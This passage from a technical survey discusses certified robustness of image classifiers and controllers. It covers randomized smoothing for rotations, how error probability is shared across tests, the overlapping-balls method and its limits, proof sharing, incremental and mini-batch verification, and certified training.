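These bounds are consistent with a true interpolation error of about 0.03 with 556 outer angles and about 0.3 with 56. The rest of each bound is slack. Adding inner angles reduces this slack, but only adding outer angles reduces the true error.

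The first two rows show how much the slack matters at σ = 0.05. With σ_b = 0.2, the brightness change counts as a distance of 0.025. With 2,000 inner angles, the radius must exceed 0.056, which requires a vote probability of about 87% at every outer angle. With 200 inner angles, the radius must exceed 0.133, which requires a vote probability of 99.6%.

The faster calculation of M also made certification slower overall, because TSS collects votes in batches and moves on to the next angle as soon as the radius is large enough. If the votes are unanimous, one batch of 256 certifies a radius of 0.056, but a radius of 0.133 takes 14 batches. Certification took an average of 490 seconds per image with 200 inner angles and 62 seconds with 2,000. TSS also stops at the first angle that fails, which is why runs with error bounds far too large to certify took only a few seconds.

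### Results for rotation

The main results of Li and colleagues date from 2021 and cover 500 test images per dataset. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier gets right:

| Dataset and rotation | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 50° | 0.12 | 99.4% | 97.4% | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 0.05 | 83.2% | 70.6% | 52.8 |
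| CIFAR-10, up to 30° | 0.05 | 82.6% | 63.6% | 141.0 |
| ImageNet, up to 30° | 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 2,358.1 |

They presented the ImageNet result as the first rigorous certificate of this kind on that dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 30°, DeepG certified 10.6% of images, taking about 1,000 seconds per image, although on a different network.

Super-DeepG has since become competitive with TSS on small images. It certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, which is 88% of the images its network classified correctly. The corresponding figure for TSS is 85%, and Super-DeepG was much faster. The higher overall rate of TSS therefore comes from a more accurate classifier, and its certificates are only probabilistic. The tests used different images and hardware, so small differences mean little.

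Deterministic methods have made less progress on ImageNet. Super-DeepG's test on TinyImageNet went up to 5°, a sixth of the range that TSS covered on larger images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up smoothing by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper certified norm balls, and a rotation cover consists of many such balls.

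The smoothing used for the ImageNet certificate reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 74.4% to 46.2%. Li and colleagues also attacked both the undefended network and the smoothed classifier with rotations of up to 30°. The undefended network still classified 37.0% of images correctly at every angle the attacks tried, and the smoothed classifier 37.8%. Smoothing therefore made almost no difference to accuracy under attack, but it made robustness provable for most of the images that the smoothed classifier still classified correctly.

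Their choice of noise level for ImageNet was a compromise between larger certified radii and fewer errors:

| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified for rotations up to 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

An earlier method by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) also combined smoothing with a bound on the interpolation error, but computed the bound with interval arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that it certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30°. On ImageNet, the intervals were too loose and took too long to compute, so Fischer and colleagues estimated the error from samples. They certified 16% of images this way, but only against an attacker who tries ten random rotations, not one who can search for the worst angle.

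### Point clouds and camera motion

Rotating a point cloud involves no blending, so two rotations about the same axis combine exactly into a single rotation. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) could therefore certify such rotations with a single certificate, as with brightness. The same is true of twisting, which rotates each point by an angle proportional to its height. For twists of up to 20° in either direction, *TPC* certified 83.8% of point clouds with 99.9% confidence, while a deterministic method based on linear bounds certified 20.3%.

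Tapering does need a cover. It moves each point towards or away from a vertical axis by an amount that depends on its height, and two tapers in a row are not equivalent to one. Chu and colleagues scale every cloud to fit in a ball of radius 1. For a point at height z and distance ρ from the axis, changing the taper parameter by one unit moves the point by ρ·|z|, which is at most 1/2 inside the ball. If the samples divide the range from −r to r into k equal steps, every parameter is within r/k of a sample, so each point moves by at most r/(2k). For P points, the distance between the two clouds is at most

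r√P/(2k)

The range passes if every certified radius is at least this large. With r = 0.5 and 100 steps, the required radius is 0.02 for 64 points and 0.08 for 1,024 points. This formula replaces the second level of sampling.

Covering a range of camera motion would require a limit on how far the image moves per degree of turn or metre of shift. The slope limits that Durand and colleagues derived for their deterministic pixel bounds could provide this limit.

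### Sharing the error probability

A smoothing certificate can be wrong if the votes happen to be unusually favourable. If TSS allowed each of 556 tests an error probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one radius was too large could be as high as 55.6%. The chance of any error is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the tests are not independent, so the usual remedy is to divide the total allowed error probability by the number of tests.

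Li and colleagues divide the total error probability equally among the tests. With a total of 0.001, each of the 556 tests gets about 0.0000018. This reduces the radius only slightly. If all 10,000 noisy copies are classified correctly, the highest lower bound on pA with error probability a is a^(1/10,000). At a = 0.001, the bound is 0.99931 and the radius is 3.20σ. At a = 0.0000018, the bound is 0.99868 and the radius is 3.01σ. Restoring the original radius would take about 19,200 noisy copies, all classified correctly.

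Dividing the allowance ensures that all 556 radii are valid at once, but a yes-or-no guarantee for the whole range doesn't require that. Suppose the smoothed classifier gives a wrong answer at some angle. The true radius of the nearest sampled image is then at most M, so TSS can certify the range only if the test for that particular image passes by mistake. The chance of this is at most the allowance for one test, so each test could use the full 0.001.

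This leaves room for another source of error in TSS. It recomputes the radius after every batch of votes and stops once the radius is large enough, so each angle gets several chances to pass by luck. The published algorithm allows the same error probability at every check, without correcting for the repetition. On CIFAR-10, each angle can take up to 40 batches, so the chance of a mistaken pass at any one angle is at most 40 × 0.0000018, or about 0.00007. This is well below 0.001, so the guarantee for the range still holds. The guarantee that all 556 radii are correct at once is weaker, because its error bound rises from 0.1% to 4%.

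Some methods also divide the allowance among classes. TSS instead estimates only pA and assumes that all the remaining votes could go to a single other class, which understates the radius when those votes are spread out. With pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, while assuming pB = 0.4 gives 0.25σ. But estimating every class separately divides the allowance by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared the two approaches on ImageNet with 10,000 votes per image. Dividing the allowance worked better at large radii, and estimating pA alone worked better at small ones. The paper also proposes a new confidence interval that performs well at both.

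These methods bound the probability of error for each image separately. If each of 500 test images has an error probability of at most 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5.

### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

The main argument for smoothing is that it scales to large networks. When Li and colleagues wrote their survey *SoK*, complete verifiers scaled to CIFAR-10 and linear relaxations scaled to TinyImageNet. Verifiers have improved since, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes most of them as limited to models much smaller than those used in practice.

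The possibility of error is a weaker objection than it may seem. The survey's definition of a probabilistic method requires the randomness to be independent of the input, so an attacker cannot choose an image for which errors are more likely. Reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many unanimous votes for the same radius. Deterministic certificates can also fail, through rounding or mistakes in the verifier, and usually nobody quantifies that risk.

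A more serious limitation is that the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, as *Position* (2025) points out. To get the guarantee, users have to deploy that classifier, which means running the network many times for every prediction.

Even then, the deployed program only approximates the smoothed classifier, because it uses a finite number of votes. Near the edge of a certified ball, the correct class may have a probability only slightly above one half. With two classes and a probability of 0.51, the correct class loses a vote among 100 noisy copies about 38% of the time. The program then needs many more votes, or has to return no answer when the result is close. A deterministic certificate avoids this problem because it applies to a single run of the network.

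In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose a weaker guarantee that takes much less computation. They calibrate a fast test on a sample of images so that, on average, it wrongly approves at most a chosen share of future images, such as 5%. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of images after one run of the network, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% after 1,950 runs.

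These approvals cannot replace the local certificates in a rotation cover. The 5% limit holds on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration sample, and does not guarantee anything about a particular image. The 556 rotated copies of one digit were not drawn this way, and a single wrong approval among them would make the combined certificate false.

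## Enlarging a certified radius with overlapping balls

In a rotation cover, each certified ball only has to reach the next one along the path. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) proposed using overlapping balls to certify a larger radius around a single image.

The formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gives the largest radius that follows from the vote shares at the image itself. Cullen and colleagues also wanted to use the votes at neighbouring images. Certified balls with the same noise level σ have the same class if they overlap, a property the team calls transitivity. The distance from the image to the nearest point outside the union of the balls is therefore also a certified radius, and it might be larger than the radius of the image's own ball.

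### One neighbouring ball

Let x₁ be the image, with certified radius r₁, and x₂ a neighbour with radius r₂. If the second ball contains the first, the nearest point on its edge lies on the far side of x₁ from x₂, at the distance

r′ = r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖

For example, a neighbour 0.3 away with a radius of 0.9 would give the image a radius of 0.6, even if its own radius were only 0.5.

To find a good neighbour, the program starts at the image and moves x₂ step by step in the direction that increases r′, keeping the largest r′ it finds. The search needs the slope of the vote shares, but a single vote jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. Cullen and colleagues tried two solutions. One estimates the slope by averaging the noise vectors that produced a vote for the winning class. The other replaces each vote with a Gumbel-Softmax, a randomised smooth substitute, and computes the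 slope through the network.

### Why one ball cannot help

The numbers in the example are impossible for exact radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), by Salman, Li and colleagues, proves that if p is a class's probability under the noise, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The certified radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB). Moving the centre by a distance d can raise Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/σ and lower Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most d/σ, so the radius grows by at most (σ/2)(2d/σ) = d. Therefore r₂ is at most r₁ + d, and r′ = r₂ − d is at most r₁.

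In the example, a neighbour 0.3 away can have a radius of at most 0.8. A radius of 0.8 gives r′ = 0.5, which is the radius the image already had.

### The reported gains

Cullen and colleagues nevertheless reported larger radii. They tested an 18-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1,500 noisy copies per estimate, and on TinyImageNet with 1,000. On TinyImageNet, their methods increased the radius for more than 80% of images, and the average increase at σ = 0.5 was about 5%. The gain grew roughly in proportion to σ. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, which rewards large certified radii, the share of images certified at a given radius rose by about 4 percentage points.

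The search takes much longer than ordinary certification. These are the average seconds per image with 1,000 noisy copies per estimate. In each pair, the first number is for a search that estimates the slopes for the first extra ball from the noise, and the second is for one that computes them through the network. Both searches compute the slopes for the second extra ball through the network:

| Dataset | Ordinary certificate | One extra ball | Two extra balls |
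|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.66 / 2.17 | 2.94 / 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.76 / 2.08 | 3.83 / 4.62 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.12 | 1.13 / 2.87 | 5.61 / 7.95 |

### Where the one-ball gains could come from

The limit on r′ applies to exact radii, but the program only has lower bounds computed from a finite number of votes, and these bounds vary from one sample to the next. The published algorithm draws new noise at every step and keeps the largest r′, so it tends to select centres where the votes were favourable by chance.

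This selection can increase the computed radius even without a second ball. Suppose σ = 1 and 80% of noisy copies get the right class, so the exact radius is 0.84 if all other votes count for one class. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the computed radius is typically about 0.70. Repeating the test eight times on the same image and keeping the largest radius gives about 0.76 on average, an increase of 9%. Eight repeats is realistic because the faster one-ball search took eight to ten times as long as an ordinary certificate. A single test with all 8,000 copies would give a larger radius, about 0.79.

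Selection is therefore large enough to explain an average gain of 5%. It would also explain why the gain grows with σ, because more noise makes the vote closer, and sampling error is then larger relative to the radius. Cullen and colleagues argue instead that more noise gives the second-placed class more votes, which gives the search more information.

A certificate can still be correct when its gain comes from selection. In the example, 0.76 is below the exact radius of 0.84. But each of the eight tests has a chance of overstating the radius, so the total chance of error could reach 0.8% instead of 0.1%. The published algorithm does not correct for this, though dividing the error allowance among the tests would. The gain is also limited, because it recovers only part of the radius lost through sampling.

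The estimator is another possible cause. The rate limit holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so replacing votes with a Gumbel-Softmax cannot exceed it if both centres use the same estimator. But if the image's own radius came from votes and the neighbour's from the Gumbel-Softmax, the two radii would belong to different smoothed classifiers, and the balls would not combine. This mismatch could explain only part of the results, because the version that counts ordinary votes also showed gains.

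The confidence intervals may also contribute. To save time, the program merges all classes with fewer than five votes before computing the intervals. The number of merged classes can differ between centres, which changes the width of the intervals and so the computed radius.

The published results do not separate these causes. One test would be to draw new votes at the chosen centre and recompute r′. Another would be to repeat the experiment with far more noisy copies, which should shrink any gain that comes from sampling. Cullen and colleagues posted only one version of the paper, in October 2022, and it includes neither test.

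### The edge of the input domain

One neighbouring ball can help in a different way, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Part of a certified ball may contain only impossible images, where a violation would not matter.

Suppose that, among images with two pixels, x₁ = (0.1, 0.5) has a certified radius of 0.3 and x₂ = (0.3, 0.5) has one of 0.5. The formula gives r′ = 0.3, which is no improvement. But the nearest point to x₁ on the second ball's edge is (−0.2, 0.5), which is not a possible image because brightness cannot be negative. The nearest possible images on that edge are (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9), which are 0.41 away from x₁, so its certified radius rises from 0.3 to 0.41. The initial radii are consistent with the rate limit and occur, for example, if the network changes its answer only where the first pixel would be below −0.2.

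The image's own ball offers no such gain. It reaches exactly 0.3 in every direction, and some of those directions lead to possible images.

However, the formula Cullen and colleagues printed for this case can overstate the radius. For each pixel where the second ball crosses the nearer limit, 0 or 1, the formula computes the distance from x₁ to the place where the ball's edge crosses that limit. It then takes the largest of these distances. This assumes that the nearest point on the ball's edge is outside the valid pixel range whenever any part of the ball is.

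Suppose x₁ = (0.49, 0.4), x₂ = (0.6, 0.4) and r₂ = 0.5. The point on the second ball's edge nearest to x₁ is (0.1, 0.4), which is a possible image, so this ball certifies a radius of only 0.39 around x₁. Because the ball also extends below zero brightness for the second pixel, the printed formula gives 0.44. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the reported radii are too large. The main comparison uses whichever variant did best, including the treatment of the edge.

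### Two balls on opposite sides

The weak point of the second ball is the side of x₁ facing away from x₂. Cullen and colleagues therefore add a third ball, with its centre x₃ on that side, on the straight line through x₂ and x₁. If neither of the two added balls contains the other, the nearest points outside their union lie on the rim where their surfaces meet. All points on the rim are equally far from x₁. With d₂ and d₃ as the distances of the two centres from x₁, the combined radius is

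r″ = √((d₂(r₃² − d₃²) + d₃(r₂² − d₂²)) / (d₂ + d₃))

For two balls of the same radius r at the same distance d, this reduces to √(r² − d²), by Pythagoras' theorem.

The rate limit does not rule out an improvement here. If r₁ is 1 and the two centres are each 0.5 away, each ball may have a radius of up to 1.5. At that maximum, the combined radius is √(1.5² − 0.5²), or about 1.41.

The two balls cannot both reach that limit, though. Let q be the probability that a noisy copy gets a class other than the winning one, and take the radius to be σΦ⁻¹(1 − q). The average of the noise densities around the two neighbours is everywhere at least e^(−d²/2σ²) times the density around x₁, so the average of q over the two neighbours is at least that fraction of its value at x₁.

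With σ = 1 and r₁ = 1, q is 0.159 at the image. At a distance of 0.5 the fraction is 0.88, so q averages at least 0.140 at the two neighbours. If their balls are equal, each has a radius of at most 1.08. The combined radius is then at most 0.96, which is less than the image's own radius. By the same argument, equal balls at equal distances never improve the exact radius, whatever σ and d are.

Unequal balls can increase the certified radius, but the gain may be tiny. Suppose σ = 1 and the network errs only in a strip 0.01 wide, at a distance of 5 from the image. With one centre a unit closer to the strip and the other a unit farther away, the radius rises from 5.543 to 5.544. A sample of 1,000 noisy copies is too small to detect this increase, because it can certify a radius of at most about 2.5 at this noise level and 99.9% confidence. Much of the reported gain from two balls may therefore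 also come from sampling and selection.

### Why further balls add little

Every point on the rim is equally close to x₁, so additional balls raise the radius only if together they cover the whole rim. The rim is two points for images with two pixels, a circle for three pixels, and a sphere in d − 1 dimensions for d pixels.

We can count the balls needed in the limiting case if every further ball also has a radius of 1.5 and a centre 0.5 from the image. To raise the combined radius from 1.41 to 1.5, the balls must cover every point at a distance of 1.5 from the image. Each ball covers the points within about 80° of the direction of its centre, so three balls are enough in the plane.

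In high dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so very few lie within 80° of it. For an MNIST image, with 784 pixels, one ball covers less than 1/120,000 of all directions, so more than 120,000 balls are needed. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, more than 10¹⁹ are needed.

Cullen and colleagues reached the same conclusion using the kissing number, which is the most equal balls that can touch a central ball without overlapping one another. It is 12 in three dimensions, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24. They argue that covering the rim would take even more balls than the kissing number, and they use no more than two.

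This difficulty does not arise for a rotation path, which is one-dimensional however many pixels the image has. A row of balls covers the path even if each ball leaves most directions uncovered.

### Later work

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023), by the same team, avoids extensions that take much more computation and looks for larger radii using only the votes at the image itself. It applies several certification formulas to those votes and keeps the largest radius. This needs no correction for repeated attempts, because all the formulas use the same confidence bounds, and if those bounds are right, every radius is valid. That reasoning does not apply to the search for better balls, which draws new noise at each centre.

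On ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies, the combination raised the median radius from 1.57 to 1.59 at σ = 1 and from 1.49 to 1.76 at σ = 2. The baseline was a simplified formula, σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives no certificate when the winning class has less than half the votes. With pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1, for example, the full formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter still gives a radius of 0.51σ. The full formula is already the best possible for given values of pA and pB, so at least part of the improvement comes from the weaker baseline.

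## Lowering the cost of certifying many cells

Certified regions are hard to enlarge, so a large perturbation set usually needs many cells. Neighbouring cells contain similar images, so a verifier that treats each cell separately repeats much of its work. It can save time by sharing work between cells or by processing them together. Developers can also train the network so that wider cells can be certified.

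### Sharing proofs between segments

At each layer of a network, a verifier computes a set that contains every value the neurons can take for images in the cell. If this set lies inside one that the verifier has already proved safe, the cell is safe too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) calls this proof sharing and the reusable set a template.

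Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons with values h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network computes the margin h₁ − h₂ + 4. The template is the box with h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 3, where the margin is at least 1. A new segment has h₁ between 0.4 and 1.5 and h₂ between 1.2 and 2.8. It lies inside the template, so the verifier certifies it immediately. If h₂ could reach 3.1, the segment would not match, although its margin would still be at least 1.3. The verifier would then continue through the remaining layers as usual, so a failed match adds a little time but does not prevent certification.

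Two sets of images can match at a hidden layer even if they barely overlap at the input. Fischer and colleagues compared arbitrary changes to a 2-by-2 patch of an MNIST digit with a ball of changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel. A patch can change its four pixels by far more than 0.1, so its images do not all lie in the ball. But the neuron values for the patch lay inside those for the ball in 61% of cases after the network's first layer, and in 83% after the fifth. This is likely partly because the bounds loosen with every layer, which enlarges the template, and partly because networks tend to map similar images to similar neuron values.

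For rotation, the program makes a template in three steps:

1. Rotate the image to the middle of the range and use binary search to look for the largest ℓ∞ ball around it that the verifier can certify.
2. Enclose the neuron values for this ball in a box at the chosen hidden layer.
3. Run the verifier on the box from that layer to the output. If it fails, use another binary search to shrink the box until it passes.

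The last step is necessary because the box is looser than the slanted shape the verifier computed for the ball. Boxes are still useful because checking whether a set fits inside one takes only two comparisons per neuron. To use several templates, the program divides the range into equal intervals and makes a template at the middle of each.

If a network has L equally expensive layers, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the segments match, the average segment takes

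1 − ρ(1 − k/L)

of the time for a full run, plus the time for making and checking templates. With seven layers and a template at the second, this is 32% of the time if 95% of segments match, and 71% if only 40% do. An earlier template saves more layers but matches less often. In the patch experiments on MNIST, a template at the first layer made verification 1.08 times as fast, while templates at the second, third and fourth layers gave 1.83, 1.72 and 1.49.

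On rotation segments, the benefit depended strongly on the range. The tests with rotations of up to 2° also included small changes in contrast and brightness:

| Rotation range | Segments | Templates | Segments matched | Seconds without / with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2° | 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 3.06 / 1.87 |
| Up to 2° | 10 | 1 | 94.9% | 38.50 / 13.38 |
| Up to 40° | 200 | 1 | 38.0% | 11.79 / 9.15 |
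| Up to 40° | 200 | 3 | 58.5% | 11.79 / 8.34 |

Templates made verification up to 2.9 times as fast on the narrow range. On the wide range, one template has to cover images rotated by up to 40° from its centre, and even three templates made verification only 1.4 times as fast. Sharing also did not help with segments that the verifier could not prove. The verifier certified 82.1% of the 200 segments on average, but it certified every segment for only 15% of the images.

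These tests used fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small neighbourhood, so a large change to a few pixels stays concentrated for several layers. Fischer and colleagues therefore expect matches in convolutional networks only at later layers, where a match saves little work.

### Reusing the splits after the network changes

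Developers often fine-tune a network or round its weights to make it faster. The old certificates do not apply to the new network, but the old division into cells may still suit it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that stores the tree of splits from the original verification and starts from it when verifying the updated network. The two networks must have the same architecture.

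In the IVAN paper's worked example, ordinary branch and bound computes nine bounds, four on cells it then has to split and five on the final cells. IVAN can compute new bounds on only the five final cells. These cells cover the whole problem, so if all five pass, the new network is certified.

Skipping the cells that would fail saves, by itself, just under half of the bounds, because a tree with K final cells has K − 1 cells that failed and were split. In the rotation example where repeated halving produced 200 segments, the number of bounds would fall from 399 to 200.

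IVAN saves more computation by improving the tree. It removes splits that barely raised the bound on the original network and prioritizes those that worked well. In the worked example, the improved tree has two splits and three final cells. IVAN goes directly to those cells, so it computes only three bounds for the new network.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with neuron splits, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu, with input splits. Ugare and colleagues prove that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change little enough. After a larger change, the old splits may no longer suit the network, and the verifier has to bound and split further.

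### Analysing several inputs together

Proof sharing saves computation only once it has a template. BaVerLy, from *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), instead groups several inputs and proves them robust in one calculation. It bounds the ball around each input separately up to a middle layer, then uses an integer programming solver to verify the rest of the network on the union of the resulting boxes.

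The union matters because one large box around all the smaller ones could include values that no input produces. Suppose a neuron's value h lies between 0 and 1 for one input and between 3 and 4 for another, and the margin is |h − 2| − 0.5. The margin is at least 0.5 on both intervals, but a single interval from 0 to 4 would include h = 2, where the margin is −0.5.

If the solver finds no violation, every ball in the group is robust. Otherwise, a variable in its answer identifies which ball the violation belongs to. The violation may be false, because the bounds up to the middle layer are loose, so BaVerLy checks that ball separately with complete verification. It then excludes that ball from the solver's search and continues with the others without restarting.

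When several inputs are verified together, each neuron that is on for some and off for others adds a case to the problem, and the solver's time can grow exponentially with the number of such neurons. BaVerLy therefore groups inputs for which nearly the same neurons are on, and learns a suitable group size from the speed of earlier groups. It was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying one input at a time, and at best 4.1 times as fast, which cut the time from 24 hours to six.

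These figures are for balls around separate images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen expect the method to also work for the cells of a divided perturbation set. Neighbouring rotation segments are promising candidates because their images are very similar.

### Running cells in parallel

Local certificates do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many at once. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports that the Fast Geometric Verifier bounded the pixels of 256 MNIST images over a range of rotations in 0.0029 seconds on a GPU, compared with 0.25 seconds on a CPU processing one image at a time. The older algorithm in Semantify-NN took 33.1 seconds, so the better algorithm accounts for a speedup of about 130 times and the parallel hardware for a further 86 times.

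Parallel hardware reduces the running time, but the total work still grows with the number of cells. In the CIFAR-10 shearing test by Cohen and colleagues, increasing the number of interval segments from 160 to 1,600 only tripled the time, probably because 160 segments left much of the GPU idle. Each further tenfold increase multiplied the time by eight or nine.

Branch and bound also cannot run all its steps in parallel, because the verifier splits a cell only after its bound has failed. In the example with 399 bounds, the narrowest segments come from 11 halvings, so the proof takes at least 12 rounds on any hardware. Equal division needs about 1,200 segments, but a GPU that could bound 2,000 at once would finish them in one round. As a compromise, the verifier could begin with 64 equal segments. Every wider segment fails in this example, so the verifier would avoid 63 useless bounds and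 finish in six rounds.

The slowest cell determines when the proof is complete. If 59 cells take a second each and the sixtieth takes an hour, using sixty machines instead of one saves less than a minute. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as reporting success only when no unproved cell remains. If it reaches the time limit first, the result is inconclusive, however many cells have passed.

Memory also limits the size of the batch that α,β-CROWN bounds in each round. Larger batches use the GPU more efficiently, as long as their bounds fit in memory.

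### Training on one random segment at a time

Certified Geometric Training, the training method in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, makes the network's interval bounds tighter, so that wider segments pass. Ideally, it would minimise this loss for an image x with correct class y, over a range divided into K segments:

κ·ℓ(f(x), y) + ((1 − κ)/K)·Σₖ ℓ(f̂(segment k), y)

Here ℓ penalizes scoring the correct class too low relative to the others, f(x) is the network's ordinary output, and f̂ is the worst output that the interval bounds allow on a segment. The weight κ balances ordinary accuracy against certification.

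Computing this sum takes K interval runs per image at every training step. For rotations from −30° to 30° in segments of 0.5°, K is 120. The method therefore picks a random angle θ and uses only the segment that extends ν to either side of it:

κ·ℓ(f(x rotated by θ), y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(f̂(θ − ν to θ + ν), y)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ν = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the segment. Over many steps, the random segments represent the whole range on average.

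A low average loss does not certify the range, because one bad segment among 120 hardly changes the average. Training may also never sample that segment. The MNIST networks trained with the interval term for 85 epochs (passes through the training images), so even if every segment had been 0.5° wide throughout, training would not have sampled a given angle for about 49% of the images. Each training step also changes the weights, so a segment that passed earlier can fail later. The verifier therefore still has to certify every segment of every image with the final weights.

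The method gave much higher certified rates than the alternatives when the Fast Geometric Verifier checked all the networks. Each entry gives ordinary accuracy, then the certified rate:

| Training | MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed images | 99.4% / 0% | 83.7% / 0.04% |
| Transformed images with adversarial noise | 99.4% / 0% | 76.7% / 38.8% |
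| Interval bounds on ℓ∞ balls around transformed images | 98.5% / 82.6% | 62.2% / 46.4% |
| Certified Geometric Training | 99.2% / 89.8% | 80.5% / 63.2% |

Interval bounds often fail to certify robust networks, so the rates near zero do not show that those networks are fragile. The comparison with ℓ∞ balls is more informative. Training on balls requires the network to handle many images that no rotation produces, and on CIFAR-10 this reduced both ordinary accuracy and the certified rate.

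Certified Geometric Training lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 percentage points compared with training on transformed images alone. Training also took 18% longer per epoch and used about three times as much GPU memory. Larger networks can recover some accuracy. On TinyImageNet, for rotations of up to 5°, replacing a seven-layer network with a much larger one raised ordinary accuracy from 26.0% to 32.2% and the certified rate from 13.1% to 17.4%. Memory use rose from 4.4 to 34 gigabytes, partly because training used larger batches.

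Accuracy does not always fall. On the steering task, the average error was 5.36°, compared with 6.07° for ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to prevent overfitting, had an even lower error of 4.85° but barely narrowed the certified range.

### Refining the cells during training

Certified Geometric Training samples segments because every training image has its own rotation range. A controller has only one region of states to cover, so training can keep a set of cells that covers all of it and use every cell in each epoch. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with CT-BaB, a method that trains a controller together with its Lyapunov function.

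Training begins with a coarse grid. For each cell, the program computes an upper bound on the worst violation of the stability conditions, and the loss penalises bounds above zero. The loss also penalises the worst violation that an attack finds in the cell, which removes obvious failures quickly. After each epoch, the program halves every cell it could not certify, trying each dimension and choosing the one that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves. The cells therefore become small only in the difficult parts of the region.

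The loss also needs a term that rewards a large guaranteed region. The stability guarantee applies only where the Lyapunov function is below a threshold, so without this term, training could satisfy the conditions by making the function large almost everywhere, leaving hardly any states covered by the guarantee.

Later training steps can undo earlier certificates here too, and a small share of cells may remain unproved when training ends. α,β-CROWN therefore verifies the finished controller, starting from the cells that training produced.

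Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with an earlier method that trains on individual violations. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, CT-BaB reduced final verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and guaranteed a region 16 times as large. When the controller had to estimate the quadrotor's state from limited measurements, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region was 164 times as large. Verification was faster both because the network was easier to verify and because verification started from the training cells.

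The list of cells takes memory and can grow throughout training, so the program can stop splitting cells once the list reaches a maximum size. The experiments never reached that limit, but they covered only systems with few state variables. With more variables, even the initial grid becomes large.
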